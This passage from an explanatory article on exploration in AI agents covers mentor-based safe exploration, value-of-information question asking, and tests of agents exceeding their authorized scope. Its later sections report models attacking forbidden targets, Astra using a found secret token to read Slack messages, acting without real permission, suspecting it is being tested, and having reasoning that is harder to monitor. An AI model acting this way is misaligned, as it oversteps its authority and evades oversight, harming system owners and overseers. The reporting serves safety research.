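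This argument reverses Leike and Hutter's, in which the possibility of an imaginary hell kept the agent in the corridor. Here, the agent goes up the building because of an imaginary heaven. An ideal planner multiplies the value of heaven by its tiny probability and compares the result with the danger, so it may decide to stop exploring, as with the doubtful button. Cohen and colleagues consider that reasonable. Their theorem is therefore a reason not to require an agent to find the best policy in every environment, and it doesn't weaken the case for instrumental exploration. However, an ideal planner can still be reckless if its prior gives a real danger too low a probability, and in some environments a single mistake can be disastrous.

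### Leaving the risks to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee that explores only by letting a mentor, who could be a human, choose its actions. It defers to the mentor more often when it expects to learn more. They prove that Mentee eventually earns at least as much reward as its mentor would and that it defers less and less often.

They tested Mentee on a ten-by-ten grid with hidden rewards and permanent traps. The mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Mentee earned more reward than the mentor, and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on 6.7% of its steps. Only its exploration is safe, so it can still walk into a trap when it is wrongly confident about the route.

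*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) addresses that weakness by making the agent assume the worst. The agent collects its models of the world, starting with the most probable, until their total probability exceeds a threshold β. It then chooses the plan with the highest worst-case reward across those models. Suppose a robot thinks a door leads to a closet with 90% probability, an open elevator shaft with 6%, and something else with 4%. If β is 0.85, the robot considers only the closet and drives in. If β is 0.95, it also considers the shaft and stays out.

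A pessimistic agent would rarely explore, so this one has a mentor too. At each step it draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor from its beliefs, and uses them to calculate how much reward the mentor would get. It defers to the mentor if that reward exceeds its own worst-case estimate by more than a random margin, or if every available plan has a worst-case reward of zero.

The main safety result covers any event that has never happened before, such as a fire in the building. The probability that the agent ever causes the first one, without the mentor choosing the action, is at most

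(1 − β) / (c w)

Here w is the agent's prior probability for the true model of the world. The agent also considers a version of that model in which the event ends all reward forever, and c is that version's prior probability divided by w. The designers don't have to describe the event or even think of it. Until the event happens, no evidence can count against the version in which it is disastrous, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent always plans for that version. Cohen and Hutter in effect use the dogmatic prior, which can stop an agent from exploring, as a safety measure.

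The agent has to be extremely pessimistic for this to work. If c w is one in a thousand, keeping the probability below 1% requires a β above 0.99999. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor make many decisions at the start, so that the agent becomes more confident in the true model before it acts alone. Their proofs also need several assumptions:

- The agent's candidate models include the true model of the world and the mentor's actual policy.
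- The real environment never gives a reward below some fixed positive amount.
- The agent considers every model up to some level of complexity, and a program within that level can tell whether the event has happened.

People can rule out a catastrophe altogether only if they also trust the mentor not to cause it. The agent can run only with a very simple set of models, so Cohen and Hutter offer it as an ideal for practical methods to approximate.

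The agent can learn to do better than its mentor. If the mentor tosses a coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth ½, the agent learns to choose the better action more than half the time. But the theorem applies to good events as well as bad ones. An agent pessimistic enough to avoid causing the first fire may also leave its mentor to make the first solar cell of a new kind. This caution would suit an AI that runs a power station, but it would be a serious handicap in research, which aims to bring about things that have never happened before.

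### Asking instead of trying

For a planner, asking a person is a form of exploration, and often the safest. With four steps left, trying the unknown option raises the planner's expected reward by 0.033, while asking someone who knows how often that option yields a reward raises it by 0.32. The planner will therefore prefer to ask as long as the penalty for asking is less than 0.287. Keeping that penalty small can prevent risky experiments without forbidding them.

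Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, built a language-model assistant that, like REVOIR, asks a question only if it expects the answer to be worth more than a charge for the user's time. One test combined guessing an animal, worth 1 point, with diagnosing a disease from records of real conversations between doctors and patients, worth 10. Across all the tests, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the underlying model, the combined test gave these scores:

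| Charge per question | Value-of-information method | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 |

At the highest charge, the best alternative, asking nothing, scored 0. The assistant scored less because it kept asking questions that weren't worth the charge. It probably overestimated how much the answers would help, and Dong and colleagues did find that the models' probabilities were less reliable for diseases than for animals. How well a charge limits a real agent's exploration therefore depends on how well the agent can judge what information is worth.

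Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested whether REVOIR takes account of how easily people can correct it. In one version of the test, the assistant's first answer was final, and in another the user could correct it. When users could make corrections, REVOIR asked fewer questions and needed less clarification in total, even counting the corrections, while every other method needed more. REVOIR's behavior makes sense because an agent can also learn by acting and being corrected. But it could be dangerous in an agent that underestimates the harm of a mistake, since the agent would act first and wait for people to object. REVOIR also looks only one question ahead, so it may skip a question whose answer is useful only in combination with another.

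People can't answer every question, and some questions are intrusive. Dong and colleagues warn that an agent trying to reduce its uncertainty may ask for sensitive information, such as medical symptoms.

### OpenAI's test of authorized scope

In September 2026, OpenAI reported a test of whether agents exceed their authorized scope when a task is very hard or impossible. The tasks came from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must break into a computer system and retrieve a hidden "flag". OpenAI chose some of the hardest problems and planted a second flag in nearby infrastructure that the model had no permission to attack. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a rate of 55.4% for Sol at maximum reasoning effort. Astra solved the assigned problem legitimately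 in 1.3% of its attempts.

OpenAI says it penalized cheating and unauthorized actions in Astra's other training tasks but didn't build training environments with planted flags. Astra therefore seems to have learned a fairly general restraint, which is encouraging for designers who want an agent to leave some useful actions alone.

The test is only indirectly relevant to exploration because it counts attacks, not attempts to learn something. An agent could explore recklessly inside its authorized target and still pass, or fail by attacking a system it already understood. Sol's attacks aren't evidence of a curiosity reward, since stealing a flag is an obvious way to appear to have finished the task. But in both the test and instrumental exploration, forbidden means become more valuable to an agent when it can't reach its goal by permitted ones.

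In another test, OpenAI simulated how both models would continue 54,218 coding tasks from inside the company. Astra received fewer flags than Sol for serious misbehavior (34 versus 73) but more for searching for credentials, such as passwords and access keys. In one case, when asked to investigate duplicate notifications, Astra looked through a running service's settings, found a secret token, and used it to read Slack messages as that service. The messages could well have helped it find the fault. An agent with no curiosity reward could do the same, so removing the reward wouldn't reliably prevent this behavior.

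The UK's AI Security Institute tested how much an explicit prohibition helps. It gave Astra difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulation where internet access appeared to be on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't say whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled it out more explicitly. Such a prohibition requires someone to anticipate the behavior. Astra often tried to ask the user for permission but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies, so asking limits exploration only if the agent waits for the user's answer.

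Astra often considered that the institute's environment might be a simulation, and it may behave differently when it believes its actions are real. OpenAI also found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than Sol's. This is a particular problem for exploration that serves a goal, because an agent can search a service's settings either to repair the service or to break into it, and only its reasoning may show which.

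### The two designs compared

An agent can have a curiosity reward and also seek information for its task, in which case designers need both sets of controls.

| | Curiosity reward | Exploration that serves a goal |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Designers can see the term and record how much reward it gives, but not how far it has shaped the agent's learned values | Designers have to infer it from the agent's plans, reasoning and behavior |
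| Ease of reduction | Designers can lower the weight or delete the term, though the agent may have to relearn or they may have to retrain it | Designers can shorten the horizon, charge for exploring, supply answers or forbid actions, and most of these also affect the task |
| Response to stakes | The reward stays the same however much the task matters | The agent explores more when an answer could improve an important result, and less when exploring puts that result at risk |
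| What remains after the limit | Exploration that is worthwhile for the task, and any taste for novelty that the agent has learned | Exploration that is still worth its cost, by any route that the limits don't cover |
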